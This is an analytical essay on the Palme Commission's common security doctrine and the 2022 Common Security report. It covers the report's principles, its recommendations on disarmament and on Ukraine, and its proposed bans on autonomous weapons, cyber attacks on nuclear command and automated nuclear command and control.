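# The 2022 Common Security report and the standing of common security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

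## Common security from 1982 to the eve of the 2022 report

Common security is the view that adversaries who can destroy each other can be safe only by making each other safe. A commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme brought the term into international debate in 1982, at a low point of the Cold War. Forty years later, the Olof Palme International Center in Stockholm, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation returned to the idea in *Common Security 2022*, published weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

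The idea of common security grew out of a problem that political scientists call the security dilemma. A state that fears attack buys weapons or moves troops forward. Its neighbour sees the weapons but not the motive, and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. This can continue even if neither government wants war. Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, retells a case from the 1980s. The Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky was trying to persuade Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet military staff, that the two blocs should notify each other of their exercises. Ogarkov unfolded a map on which five arrows ran into West Germany, across a border strip marked for tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. He explained that Soviet armies trained for offence because the country would not wait for an attack as it had in 1941,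 but a planner in Bonn would hardly have seen the map as a precaution.

Both alliances paid for such precautions but gained little from them. In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, Palme (1982) told the United Nations that the ratio of forces in Europe had barely changed in twenty years, while the potential for destruction had risen steeply.

A state can hope to win a conventional arms race, but no number of nuclear weapons protects it from a nuclear attack. If each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, each side's survival depends on the other's decision not to fire. A government is more likely to fire when it believes an attack is coming, so anything that frightens one side endangers both. Egon Bahr, the West German Social Democrat who brought the idea to the commission, told Spencer (1994, *Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994*) that the potential enemy becomes the partner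 of your own security. He recalled leaving his paper on the table for two months because its conclusion went against all historical experience, in which a country became secure by beating its enemy.

Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain, start from the same facts. They conclude that mutual vulnerability keeps the peace because neither side will dare to attack first. The commission answered that nobody can make deterrence foolproof, and that a limited nuclear war was an illusion because it would require calm leaders, working communications and disciplined troops amid unprecedented devastation. Its members wanted common security to replace deterrence through armaments.

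Not every supporter went so far. The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt had spoken of a "security partnership" with the East in 1978, two years before Bahr wrote his paper, but he meant it mainly as a complement to nuclear deterrence. According to *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994), his party later turned it into a way to gradually overcome deterrence. Bahr assured the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that nothing could happen as long as mutual assured destruction held. Supporters could thus read the doctrine moderately, to mean that rivals keep their weapons and manage the danger together, or radically, to mean that they start getting rid of them.

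### The six principles and their neighbours

The commission summed up its position in six principles:

1. Every nation has a legitimate right to security.
2. Nations may not use military force to settle their disputes.
3. Governments should show restraint in expressing national policy.
4. Military superiority cannot bring security.
5. Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality.
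6. Governments should avoid linking arms negotiations to political events.

If neither side may seek superiority, the remaining goal is parity, and Palme pointed out that only the parties can define parity, by negotiating. A government that accepts this principle has therefore committed itself to talks.

The rule against linkage protects those talks. Linkage means making arms negotiations depend on a rival's conduct elsewhere, for instance by suspending them after it invades a third country. Palme called this unsound because negotiations need continuity and are not a reward for good behaviour. His position has some logic, since the danger of war is greatest when relations are worst. But it is hard for politicians, who have to negotiate with a government whose troops are fighting abroad and explain at home why this is not indulgence. The commissioners knew this difficulty at first hand, having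 begun work in September 1980, when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. They thought their most acute problem was to help save SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

Several other doctrines have similar names. Collective security assumes an aggressor whom everyone else can identify and resist, whereas Palme's commissioners deliberately did not try to establish "who was guilty of what". Indivisible security is much closer to common security. Gorbachev's adviser Cherniaev, in *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, lists indivisible security among the principles of Soviet policy in the later 1980s, and Russia has since cited it against NATO's enlargement.

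| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common security | Adversaries who can destroy each other can be safe only by making each other safe | The commission's plan for NATO and the Warsaw Pact to agree on equal conventional forces and pull back nuclear weapons |
| Collective security | All members promise to act together against any member that attacks another | The United Nations sends troops to a threatened border, which Palme called a first step towards collective security |
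| Cooperative security | Shared rules, transparency and standing institutions lower the risk of war | The Stockholm agreement of 1986, under which 35 states accepted rules on notifying, observing and inspecting military activities |
| Indivisible security | No state should strengthen its security at another's expense | Gorbachev's principle that security works only as a project of all states |
| Human security | People's freedom from fear and want, not only the safety of states | Using money spent on arms to cure diseases that kill children |

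### The commission and its proposals

Palme, then between two terms as Swedish prime minister, invited the members to serve in their personal capacities. The Olof Palme International Center counts 14 members, all men except Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* gave the number as 17 in June 1982. Five had led a state or a government, and five more had served in cabinets. The members included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Bahr had helped design Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy of rapprochement with the East. By his account, the members debated his paper long and hard before accepting it unanimously.

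The commission adopted its report on 25 April 1982, and Palme presented it to the UN General Assembly in June. The programme listed measures that governments could carry out within two years and others that they could carry out within five. Palme said that none of them required a government to give up its basic convictions. The commission wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, a treaty outlawing chemical weapons, a ban on anti-satellite systems and reductions in nuclear forces. It also proposed that the United Nations respond to border conflicts in the Third World by sending fact-finding missions, observers and, if necessary, troops before fighting broke out, without ruling on who was right.

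The most controversial proposal concerned battlefield nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against enemy troops. Because they stood near the front, armies were likely to use them early in a conflict. The commission wanted both alliances to withdraw them from a zone in Central Europe, described in a later British parliamentary question as reaching 150 kilometres on either side of the border between the two German states. Inspectors could have visited a limited number of sites on demand. The two sides first had to agree on rough parity in conventional forces, because NATO had brought nuclear weapons to Europe to make up for what it saw as inferiority in those forces. Palme thought his critics had missed this condition.

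Besides missing the condition, the critics confused a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons with a nuclear-free zone. In an exchange in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Lord Belstead objected that an ill-intentioned state could station its nuclear weapons just outside a nuclear-free zone and aim them at it. Lord Kennet replied that a zone free of battlefield weapons was not a nuclear-free zone, and Belstead promised to check what he had said. The confusion persisted in a written answer in Hansard (1989), in which the defence minister Archie Hamilton also argued against a zone free of nuclear weapons in general. He added that verification would be difficult, if not impossible, and that armies could make war more likely by rushing small, mobile weapons back in at a time of tension.

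Palme had already answered some of these objections. He argued that if the zone had little military value, as some critics said, agreeing to it carried little risk. He granted that armies could probably bring the weapons back quickly, even though moving nuclear weapons takes care, but he valued the zone chiefly as a confidence-building measure, a step that shows a rival that no attack is being prepared. Hamilton's point about a crisis is harder to answer on that basis, because moving nuclear weapons back towards the border would look like preparation for an attack when tensions were already high. The commission's case depends on the time gained before the weapons return being worth more than the alarm their return would cause.

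### Reception in the West

Barry Blechman, an American arms-control expert who worked for the commission, remembers a divided response. The report was translated into many languages and studied at many universities. In the United States, he told the Olof Palme International Center, arms-control organisations received it well, but the media and the political establishment were much less receptive, and the political atmosphere was "the opposite of the Palme Commission". The report also got little help from the United Nations. Lundin judged that the special session on disarmament at which Palme spoke produced no substantive outcome worth mentioning.

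Common security won wider support in West Germany than in the United States, where it remained a minority position. West German peace researchers and Social Democrats had been promoting the idea since the 1970s, and the mass protests against new American missiles gave them an audience. Churches and trade unions took it up, and by 1982 or 1983 opinion polls showed strong support. The conservative chancellor Helmut Kohl soon used similar language, but spoke of a "community of responsibility" to avoid the Social Democrats' slogan. Risse-Kappen dates a West German consensus on common security to the mid-1980s, before Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. He attributes the difference between the two countries partly to political culture, because West German politics rewarded compromise between opponents, while Americans tended to see the rivalry with the Soviet Union as a contest that one side had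 to lose.

### Influence on Soviet policy

The strongest claim for the commission is that it helped to end the Cold War. The Olof Palme International Center states that Gorbachev cited the importance of common security in March 1986, relying on an interview with Hans Dahlgren, who had worked in the commission's secretariat. Gorbachev's own report to the Communist Party congress in February 1986 is firmer evidence. He told the delegates that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual and that it was "vital that all should feel equally secure". Cherniaev notes that the same report still described the world as a struggle between capitalism and socialism.

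Other parts of the record are also solid. Arbatov sat on the commission, and the retired Soviet general Mikhail Milstein advised it. Gorbachev later called his own views on security "close or identical" to those of European Social Democrats, and in a meeting with the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt he named the Palme report among the sources of his "new thinking". Consistent with these views, he accepted intrusive inspections and in December 1988 announced large troop cuts without waiting for the West to match them.

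How the idea reached Gorbachev is much less certain. Bahr met him in the spring of 1985, a few weeks after he took power, and was astonished to hear him explain common security as if he had invented it. Arbatov later told Bahr that he had briefed Gorbachev after every meeting of the commission. But this is Bahr's memory of what Arbatov said, and both men had taken part in the commission and had reason to think well of it. Their account is also hard to reconcile with that of Cherniaev, who worked beside Gorbachev. He writes that the new thinking took several years to form, that it came from Gorbachev's own judgement and conscience, and that academics from institutes like Arbatov's supplied notions such as indivisible security only later. Cherniaev is not neutral either, since he is loyal to Gorbachev as the author of his own policy.

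The historian Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, takes a position between them. He agrees that scholars have overstated the role of the institutes, which did not give Gorbachev a finished doctrine, but finds that their specialists developed parts of the new thinking once Gorbachev allowed them the freedom to do so. He also observes that many people around the world already believed that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual. Similar wording is therefore weaker evidence of where Gorbachev got the idea, since he could have encountered it in several places.

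Analysts disagree about how much ideas mattered. Holloway reports that most Western analysts give them a secondary role and put more weight on American policy and the failings of the Soviet system. Risse-Kappen replies that these pressures left several courses open. China reformed its economy under roughly similar conditions but kept its repressive state. Gorbachev's immediate predecessors faced much the same economic problems and the same American build-up, yet they walked out of arms talks in 1983 and sped up the deployment of new missiles. On this view, economic decline explains why Moscow needed a new policy, and contacts with Western Social Democrats and peace researchers help explain why it chose this one.

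That case is plausible, but it shows only that the commission influenced the content of Soviet policy, not that the policy depended on it. The same exchanges between Western and Soviet experts had almost no effect under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, because in such a centralised state the idea could not affect policy until someone at the top was willing to listen.

### After the Cold War

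The Palme Commission's later report, *A world at peace* (1989), was subtitled "common security in the twenty-first century". By Lundin's figure, some 85 percent of all nuclear weapons were eliminated after the Cold War. But governments made a large share of these cuts unilaterally, not through the negotiated structure the commission had wanted. Holloway, writing while Vladimir Putin was reasserting Russian power, found that Russian leaders still regarded security in the nuclear age as mutual, but that the principle had been under strain in the United States since the mid-1990s, as a unilateralist approach gained ground.

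By 2019 several of the main agreements were no longer in force. Lundin, who had followed the negotiations of the 1980s as a young Swedish diplomat, thought the situation resembled 1983, with high tension between the major powers and harsh public language. He took some hope from the comparison, because the breakthrough had come soon after.

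## How the 2022 report was made and what it proposes

### From an anniversary project to a wartime publication

The idea for the 2022 report came from a conversation in February 2020, two years before the invasion, between Anna Sundström, secretary general of the Olof Palme International Center, and Philip Jennings, co-president of the International Peace Bureau. Their organisations sponsored the report with the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which represents unions worldwide. The Palme Center handles international work for the Swedish labour movement. The Social Democratic Party, Sweden's largest trade union confederation and the country's cooperative union founded it in 1992. The Peace Bureau campaigns for disarmament, and the sponsors describe it as the world's oldest peace organisation. A memorial fund in Palme's name supported the publication, but Sundström writes that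 the project had little money and few staff.

The International Peace Bureau came to the project with a more radical programme than the sponsors eventually published. Its *Common Security* (2022) includes a preparatory paper by the bureau's executive director, Reiner Braun, dated 11 September and evidently written in 2020. Braun wanted to dissolve military pacts, "especially the NATO". He also cautioned against equating the present with the early 1980s, because several powers were now struggling with one another instead of two blocs, and the peace movement had become much weaker.

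The project's advisory commission met on 10 June 2021, according to the Institute of Europe's *Common Security 2020* (2021), and the project was launched publicly online four days later. Sweden's Social Democratic prime minister, Stefan Löfven, introduced it. Hans Dahlgren, by then Sweden's minister for EU affairs, spoke about the work of the Palme Commission, in whose secretariat he had served. In a press release, Common Security 2022's *New global commission launched to create ‘blueprint for survival’* (2021), the organisers listed the challenges as climate change, unbalanced globalisation, crumbling disarmament treaties, the consequences of the pandemic and the decline of democracy, but did not include war between states.

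A large war in Europe seemed remote at the time. The Olof Palme International Center wrote in its concept note for the project that the Palme Commission had treated Europe as the battlefield of any future conflict, but that the 2020 Global Peace Index ranked it the most peaceful region in the world. The centre proposed focusing on Central Africa, Iran and its neighbours, Israel and Palestine, the South China Sea and Korea. It left out Ukraine, although government forces there had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014.

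The organisers planned nine public discussions and held seven, counting the launch. The others covered nuclear weapons in August 2021, climate and inequality in October, women's part in peace and security in November, cyber security and military technology in December, and public spending after the pandemic in February 2022. No session had relations between Russia and NATO as its theme. The last one took place on 15 February, nine days before Russia invaded, so the drafters had no public discussion of the war to draw on. The footnotes suggest that Clare Santry, the project's writer and editor, and her colleagues were still consulting web pages on 29 March, almost five weeks into the war.

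The sponsors launched the report in Stockholm on Thursday 21 April 2022, the date announced in ITUC's *Launch event* (2022). This was eight weeks after the invasion began and four days short of forty years after the Palme Commission adopted its own report. *Common Security 2022* (2021), a page first posted in September 2021 and later updated, again lists Löfven in the programme, now as a former prime minister. The subtitle had changed from "For Our Common Survival" to "For Our Shared Future". The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security Report 2022* (2022) also offers the text in German, French, Spanish and Russian.

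### The advisory commission

The advisory commission had 18 members. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, was the only one who had led a government, while the Palme Commission had five former heads of state or government. Jan Eliasson had been Sweden's foreign minister and deputy secretary-general of the United Nations. Ouided Bouchamaoui of Tunisia was a Nobel peace laureate, and Winnie Byanyima of Uganda had run the charity Oxfam International. Many of the other members were trade unionists, campaigners and youth representatives. Eight members were women, compared with one on the Palme Commission.

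Two members were researchers from China and Russia, America's main nuclear rivals. Tong Zhao studied nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Alexey Gromyko, a grandson of the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, directed the Institute of Europe at the Russian Academy of Sciences.

They had no American counterpart. *Neue internationale Kommission “Common Security 2022”* (2021), from the German initiative Neue Entspannungspolitik, listed 17 original members, including Barry Blechman, the arms-control expert who had worked for the Palme Commission. He is not among the final 18, although the report includes an interview with him. The two Americans who remained, Sean Conner and Anna Fendley, held posts in the Peace Bureau and the ITUC. Palme's commission had included both Arbatov and a former US secretary of state. Nobody on the new commission could tell the others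 what the US government might accept in the way a former secretary of state could, and nobody came from Ukraine, Poland or the Baltic states.

The members also committed themselves to less than Palme's commissioners, who, according to Bahr, had accepted his paper unanimously. In 2022 the sponsors thanked the advisory commission for its "invaluable input" but said the report did not necessarily reflect the views of all its members. The report therefore does not show that Gromyko accepted its description of the invasion, or that Zhao endorsed every demand on nuclear-armed states. Neither man broke with the project, and both spoke at the *Webinar on Common Security 2022* a week after the launch.

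Gromyko's views before the war are easier to establish. In *Common Security*, a speech to a Peace Bureau conference in Barcelona in October 2021, he called security an "equal and indivisible common good". He described NATO's decision to expand as the first of three shocks to Russia, followed by the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He expected nuclear deterrence to last for quite a while, but thought governments could achieve much of common security in the meantime. The report took the more radical view that deterrence had "categorically failed" to bring peace and that common security was the alternative.

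### The new principles

The drafters wrote six principles, which they said kept the spirit of the Palme Commission while reflecting new threats. The table pairs them by subject with the Commission's principles.

| Palme Commission, 1982 | 2022 report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every nation has a legitimate right to security | All people have a right to human security, meaning freedom from fear and want | People replace nations as holders of the right |
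| Nations may not use military force to settle their disputes | Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building measures must replace aggression and force | The new principle also names the means that should take the place of force |
| Governments should show restraint in expressing national policy | Nations and peoples must build trust | The aim is broader and the duty on governments less specific |
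| Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality | Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending | Nuclear disarmament becomes an explicit condition |
| Military superiority cannot bring security | No equivalent | |
| Governments should avoid linking arms negotiations to political events | No equivalent | |
| No equivalent | Cooperation, multilateralism and the rule of law are crucial to solving many of the world's problems | The concept extends beyond military threats |
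| No equivalent | Regulation and international law must cover new military technologies, including artificial intelligence | The principle names technologies, not only weapons in general |

The new wording changes what the right to security requires of a government. When the Palme Commission said that every nation had this right, it asked each government to accept that its adversary had legitimate fears. Human security belongs to individuals, so a government can violate it without threatening anyone abroad. Common Security 2022 lists authoritarian rule as one of the six main risks to common security, and says that non-democratic states threaten world peace as well as failing their own citizens.

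Yet they also want countries with different systems and ideologies to trust each other, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. A government that hears its form of rule called a danger to peace has some reason to suspect that its rivals want to replace it. Braun had seen part of this problem. In his paper for the International Peace Bureau, he argued that common security and human security could not be unified, though a peace strategy might use elements of both, and warned that governments could misuse these concepts to justify wars and "regime change".

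The remaining risks on the drafters' list are militarisation, the weakening of multilateral institutions, climate change, inequality and pandemics. The principles do not mention the last three by name, but much of the report is about them. Dahlgren defends the wider scope in an interview, saying that everyone is in the climate crisis together. Everyone does have a stake in it, but climate change is a different kind of problem from nuclear rivalry. Nuclear rivals endanger each other through fear, so each can become safer by reassuring the other. Countries burn coal for reasons other than fear of attack, so reassurance will not make them stop. Cutting emissions is usually difficult because every government would like others to bear the cost. If common security covers such cases, it means little more than international cooperation.

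It is less clear why the drafters dropped the principles on military superiority and linkage. They do not seem to have changed their minds, since Sundström writes in the foreword that more powerful weapons are not the answer, and an annex reprints the original six principles. But the rule against linkage was the most relevant of them in April 2022, when governments had to decide whether to discuss arms with a state in the middle of an invasion. The drafters apply the rule without stating it when they call for the United States and Russia to resume "strategic stability" talks, on how to keep either side from having a reason to use nuclear weapons first, immediately, without waiting for a Russian withdrawal. They offer no argument of their own for this, though they could have borrowed Palme's case against linkage.

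### Institutions and alliances

The report contains 25 recommendations in four groups, the last of which concerns new military technologies. Sundström (2022) described the recommendations in *Now is the time to talk peace* as practical steps that also set out a vision. Unlike the Palme Commission, the 2022 drafters set dates for only a few of the recommendations, and wrote that it was "for others", in particular the United Nations and civil society, to take them forward. Blechman saw the risk in this and, in his interview, advised readers to pick out measures that governments could carry out in the short term, because small steps could reduce the risk of war even if world peace could not be achieved.

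The eight recommendations in the first group concern institutions. The best known is for a "Helsinki II" process in 2025, fifty years after the Helsinki agreement, in which Eastern and Western states accepted common rules on borders, human rights and cooperation. That agreement led to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which the report recommends as a model for other regions. The drafters hoped the anniversary would be an occasion for a new settlement. But Moscow had already agreed in 1975 that frontiers were inviolable, and the report does not explain why a second promise would be more reliable.

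The 2022 Common Security report also proposes a UN peace conference every three years, modelled on the annual climate conferences, to review arms treaties and negotiate new agreements. Civil society would take part alongside governments, much as unions and employers do in the International Labour Organization. Women would make up half of the participants at every level of peace and security work. Between 1992 and 2019, according to the report, women were on average 13 per cent of negotiators and 6 per cent of signatories in major peace processes. Other proposals would bring climate risks into the UN's conflict prevention, with reparations for the countries worst affected. The UN's peacebuilding fund would also get a larger budget, partly for peace universities in regions at risk of conflict.

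The report asks bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to adopt common security and to mediate between hostile neighbours. It also proposes to "deter the creation of new military alliances" and reassess existing ones. This recommendation is much milder than Braun's demand that NATO dissolve, and it does not name NATO. It also leaves open whether a country should join an existing alliance, which Sweden and Finland were debating that month.

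### Disarmament and jobs

The second group contains four recommendations for turning military spending into a "peace dividend". The report proposes that the UN General Assembly hold a special session on disarmament in 2023 or 2024 and commit the world to cutting military spending by 2 per cent a year. Abolishing nuclear weapons would free more than $72 billion annually. The money would go to the UN's development goals, peacebuilding and new work for people in the arms industry. A UN institution for "just conversion" would help create 575 million jobs by 2030.

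These figures are hard to reconcile. The drafters put world military spending in 2020 at almost $2 trillion, so a 2 per cent cut would release about $40 billion in the first year. Eight such cuts, from 2023 to 2030, would lower annual spending by about 15 per cent, or roughly $300 billion. Divided among 575 million jobs, that comes to a little over $500 per job per year, even if governments spent it on nothing else. Public money can attract private investment, and some conversion would cost little, but most of the jobs would need another source of finance. The drafters give no calculation for the number of jobs.

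The same group contains much of the trade unions' social programme, including a World Social Summit in 2025, a global fund for social protection, basic rights for all workers, and the regularisation of more than a billion informal and platform jobs. A binding treaty would make companies check for human rights abuses in their supply chains. ITUC general secretary Sharan Burrow, who sat on the advisory commission, based the case for this programme on the International Labour Organization's constitution, which treats social justice as a condition of lasting peace. Inequality may well feed civil conflict, but the report offers little evidence that reducing it would make two nuclear-armed governments less afraid of each other. The remaining recommendation is for stricter rules on the arms trade and on explosive weapons in populated areas.

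### Nuclear weapons

The seven recommendations in the third group are closer to the Palme Commission's programme. The drafters want governments to restore lapsed agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union had given up a whole class of land-based missiles. As a first step, they ask for a moratorium on deploying such missiles in Europe, an idea Gromyko had also supported in Barcelona, with the added condition that inspectors could verify it. They want the nuclear test ban to enter into force and negotiations to begin on ending the production of material for nuclear bombs. They also want to revive the Iran nuclear deal, and they ask states that tested nuclear weapons to help the victims and clean up the test sites.

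The more ambitious proposals concern existing nuclear weapons. All nuclear-armed states would stop modernising their arsenals and take part in reductions from the start, with priority for those that have the most warheads. They would also engage with the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, at least by sending observers to its meetings. Each would adopt a policy of no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If rivals believed each other's promises, they would not have to fear a surprise nuclear strike, and a false alarm would be less likely to start a war.

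NATO never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it saw its conventional forces as the weaker ones. For the same reason, the Palme Commission had made conventional parity a condition for withdrawing battlefield nuclear weapons. The 2022 report sets no such condition for no first use, or for the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe that it asks governments to reconsider. It also lists a "nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe" among the proposals of 1982, but the actual proposal was for a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons, as Dahlgren correctly writes on the same page. Lord Kennet had corrected the same mistake in the British Parliament forty years earlier.

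### Ukraine in the report

The 2022 report calls the "Russian invasion of Ukraine" a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter" and points to the nuclear threats that accompanied it. It affirms the inviolability of borders and the Charter's ban on the use of force. It treats Russia's conduct as one case among several, and also cites the wars in Iraq and Yemen as showing disregard for international law.

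Other phrases shift attention from Russia's decision to invade to relations between states. The report calls the invasion a "catastrophic breakdown in common security", which suggests the failure of a shared arrangement more than an act by one government. It also says Ukraine has become "an epicentre of confrontation between Russia and USA/NATO", which presents Ukraine as the place where larger powers meet and gives its own government no role.

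These descriptions are compatible, since a state can commit aggression in the course of a wider rivalry, but they imply different remedies. If the main problem is a breach of the Charter, other states should concentrate on getting Russia to withdraw, whereas if it is the confrontation with NATO, they should look for an arrangement between the major powers. The 25 recommendations are closer to the second approach. They include talks between Washington and Moscow and a reassessment of alliances, but none mentions Ukraine.

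The drafters ask for a ceasefire and a peace settlement in Ukraine "without delay", in the interests of both the Ukrainian and Russian peoples, but do not suggest terms. Respect for borders would require Russian troops to leave, whereas an immediate ceasefire would have left many of them on Ukrainian territory. A diplomat could try to obtain the ceasefire first and the withdrawal later, but the drafters do not say what should happen if Russia agreed to a ceasefire but refused to withdraw.

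The report also does not discuss self-defence, which the UN Charter expressly permits, or explain how an attacked country should defend itself. It does not discuss sanctions or whether other countries should send Ukraine weapons, the main decisions European governments faced that spring. Sundström anticipated that some readers would find the report naive, and answered that the world needed "a stronger discourse for peace" now more than ever. This is a fair defence of talking about disarmament during a war, but it does not advise the Ukrainian government on what to do while the war continues.

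The omission stems partly from the short deadline and the report's worldwide scope, and partly from the concept itself. Common security offers a way to deal with a rival that arms because it is afraid. A revisionist state, which wants to change borders or the international order, may not stop when it feels safe, and its neighbour's restraint may make an attack easier. The report does not explain how a government can tell whether its rival is frightened or ambitious, or what it should do if the rival rejects the premise that both sides must be secure.

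The recommendation that comes closest to addressing this problem would give the UN General Assembly more authority over security, so that individual members could no longer paralyse the organisation. Russia had used its veto in the Security Council the day after the invasion began. But formally transferring powers would require amending the Charter, and an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members of the Council, including Russia, ratify it. The Palme Commission's plan to send UN troops to threatened borders had the same weakness, since it required the permanent members' consent, as Palme told the General Assembly in 1982.

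## What the report says about artificial intelligence and other new military technologies

The last of the six principles in the 2022 report concerns new military technologies. It calls for better regulation, international law and "responsible governance" in cyberspace, outer space and "artificial intelligence". The report puts artificial intelligence in quotation marks without explaining why, and uses the term once more, without the marks, in a passage on militarisation. The term does not appear in the recommendations, which refer to "autonomous" and "automated" systems instead.

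Six recommendations turn the principle into demands on governments:

1. Ban cyber attacks on nuclear command and control systems, and separate these from the systems that serve conventional forces.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.
3. Prohibit automated nuclear command and control.
4. Prohibit attacks on early-warning satellites and early-warning communications.
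5. Strengthen the Outer Space Treaty to prevent further militarisation of space.
6. Limit hypersonic missiles, and set a timeframe for banning them.

The Olof Palme International Center and its partners gave only about three paragraphs of argument for these demands, and the reasons differ in kind. Protecting a rival's warning and command systems is common security in the strict sense, because each side is safer when the other can see that no attack is coming. The argument against autonomous weapons is based mainly on humanitarian law and human control, and would apply even between states that did not fear each other.

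### The webinar of December 2021

The project held a webinar on these technologies on 15 December 2021. Common Security's announcement, *Cyber security and tech- threats to peace* (2021), listed drones, artificial intelligence and the militarisation of space as parts of a new arms race. The four speakers' interests match the recommendations quite closely. Bruce Gagnon coordinated a network against weapons and nuclear power in space. Jürgen Altmann, who taught in a physics department in Dortmund, was vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The committee's chair had publicly demanded a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2013. Tarja Cronberg worked with the European security programme of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and chaired the Finnish Peace Union. The sponsors wrote that the webinars contributed to the report, but did not credit specific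 recommendations to individual speakers.

The fourth speaker, the American peace researcher Michael Klare, had already published on most of these subjects. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) collects six articles that first appeared in the magazine *Arms Control Today* between December 2018 and December 2020. They cover autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyber attacks on nuclear command and the automation of command, which are the subjects of four of the six recommendations.

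Klare differed from the drafters over method. He doubted that one treaty could cover such varied technologies. He proposed starting with talks between scientists, followed by unilateral restraint, official talks on strategic stability and eventually binding agreements. The drafters went straight to bans in four of their six recommendations and wanted a timeframe for a fifth ban, on hypersonic missiles. Klare's sequence is more useful to a government looking for a first step, and closer to Barry Blechman's advice to look for measures that could work in the short term.

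### Warning and command systems

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that a government uses to oversee its nuclear weapons and order their use. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one breaks into the other's command network to slow down its tanks and aircraft. The victim's warning screens go dark, or it cannot reach its missile crews. It cannot tell whether the attacker is trying to win a conventional battle or to prevent retaliation for an imminent nuclear strike. If it fears a nuclear strike, it has a reason to fire its own weapons while it still can.

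This mistake is more likely because the major powers have saved money by using the same warning and communication links for nuclear and conventional forces. Klare calls this "entanglement", a term he borrows from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. American early-warning satellites, for example, are mainly meant to detect a nuclear attack. They also routinely detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles during the Gulf War of 1990–91, according to *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021). An enemy would therefore have a reason to blind them even in a conventional war.

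Other specialists shared the concern. IISS's *Non-Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Stability in Europe* (2022), the programme for a webinar held eight days after the report's launch, describes how cyber weapons and precision-guided missiles were blurring the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

The 2022 Common Security report proposes bans on cyber attacks and on attacks against satellites, which would keep a rival's warning systems working when it most needed them. If a state separated its nuclear and conventional networks, an enemy could attack the conventional one without seeming to prepare a nuclear strike. Each state could begin this separation on its own, without having to trust anyone, but it would have to pay for a second network. It might also lose some protection, since an enemy may leave a shared network alone for fear of nuclear escalation.

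The two bans would restrict the use of these weapons but not their possession. The Palme Commission had wanted to ban anti-satellite systems themselves. Governments may find it easier to promise not to attack certain satellites than to give up the weapons, but such a promise is less reassuring in a crisis because the rival still has the means to break it. Cyber attacks pose another problem because states also spy on each other's networks in peacetime, and a victim who discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to read messages or to disable the system.

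The ban on automated command and control is meant to keep militaries from letting machines respond when people seem too slow. Faster weapons leave commanders with more data and less time. The Pentagon's response is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme in which computers collect sensor data and offer commanders options. The programme began with conventional operations, but Klare expects it to connect eventually to nuclear command. In 2019 he asked General Jack Shanahan, the director of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, whether he had any doubts about such uses. Shanahan said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause".

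A false alarm on 3 June 1980 shows how a computer fault can look like a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the US Senate that a faulty chip had inserted the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained zeros. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes officers concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack and the displays at different command posts did not match.

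The duty officer sent the crews to their aircraft because a standing instruction required it at any indication of an attack. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers to first check the warning against data directly from the sensors under most conditions, in effect using their judgement instead of following an automatic rule.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the armed forces could not detect an attack without computers, but that only trained people could order a response. The 2022 drafters did not make this distinction. Taken literally, their ban on "automated nuclear weapons command and control systems" would cover the computers that process satellite and radar data and help officers recognise false alarms. They presumably meant that no machine should decide to launch.

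### How a shorter warning hides a false alarm

People can correct a machine's error only if they have time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen in the United States if Russia fired a missile with a flight time of about 30 minutes.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
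| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile in flight and confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon sends the order and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

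On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide, consistent with the estimate of less than ten minutes in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Transmitting the order and firing the land-based missiles then takes about ten minutes. If the flight took 20 minutes instead and the other steps took the same time, the president would have to decide by about minute 7, before the briefing on the options began.

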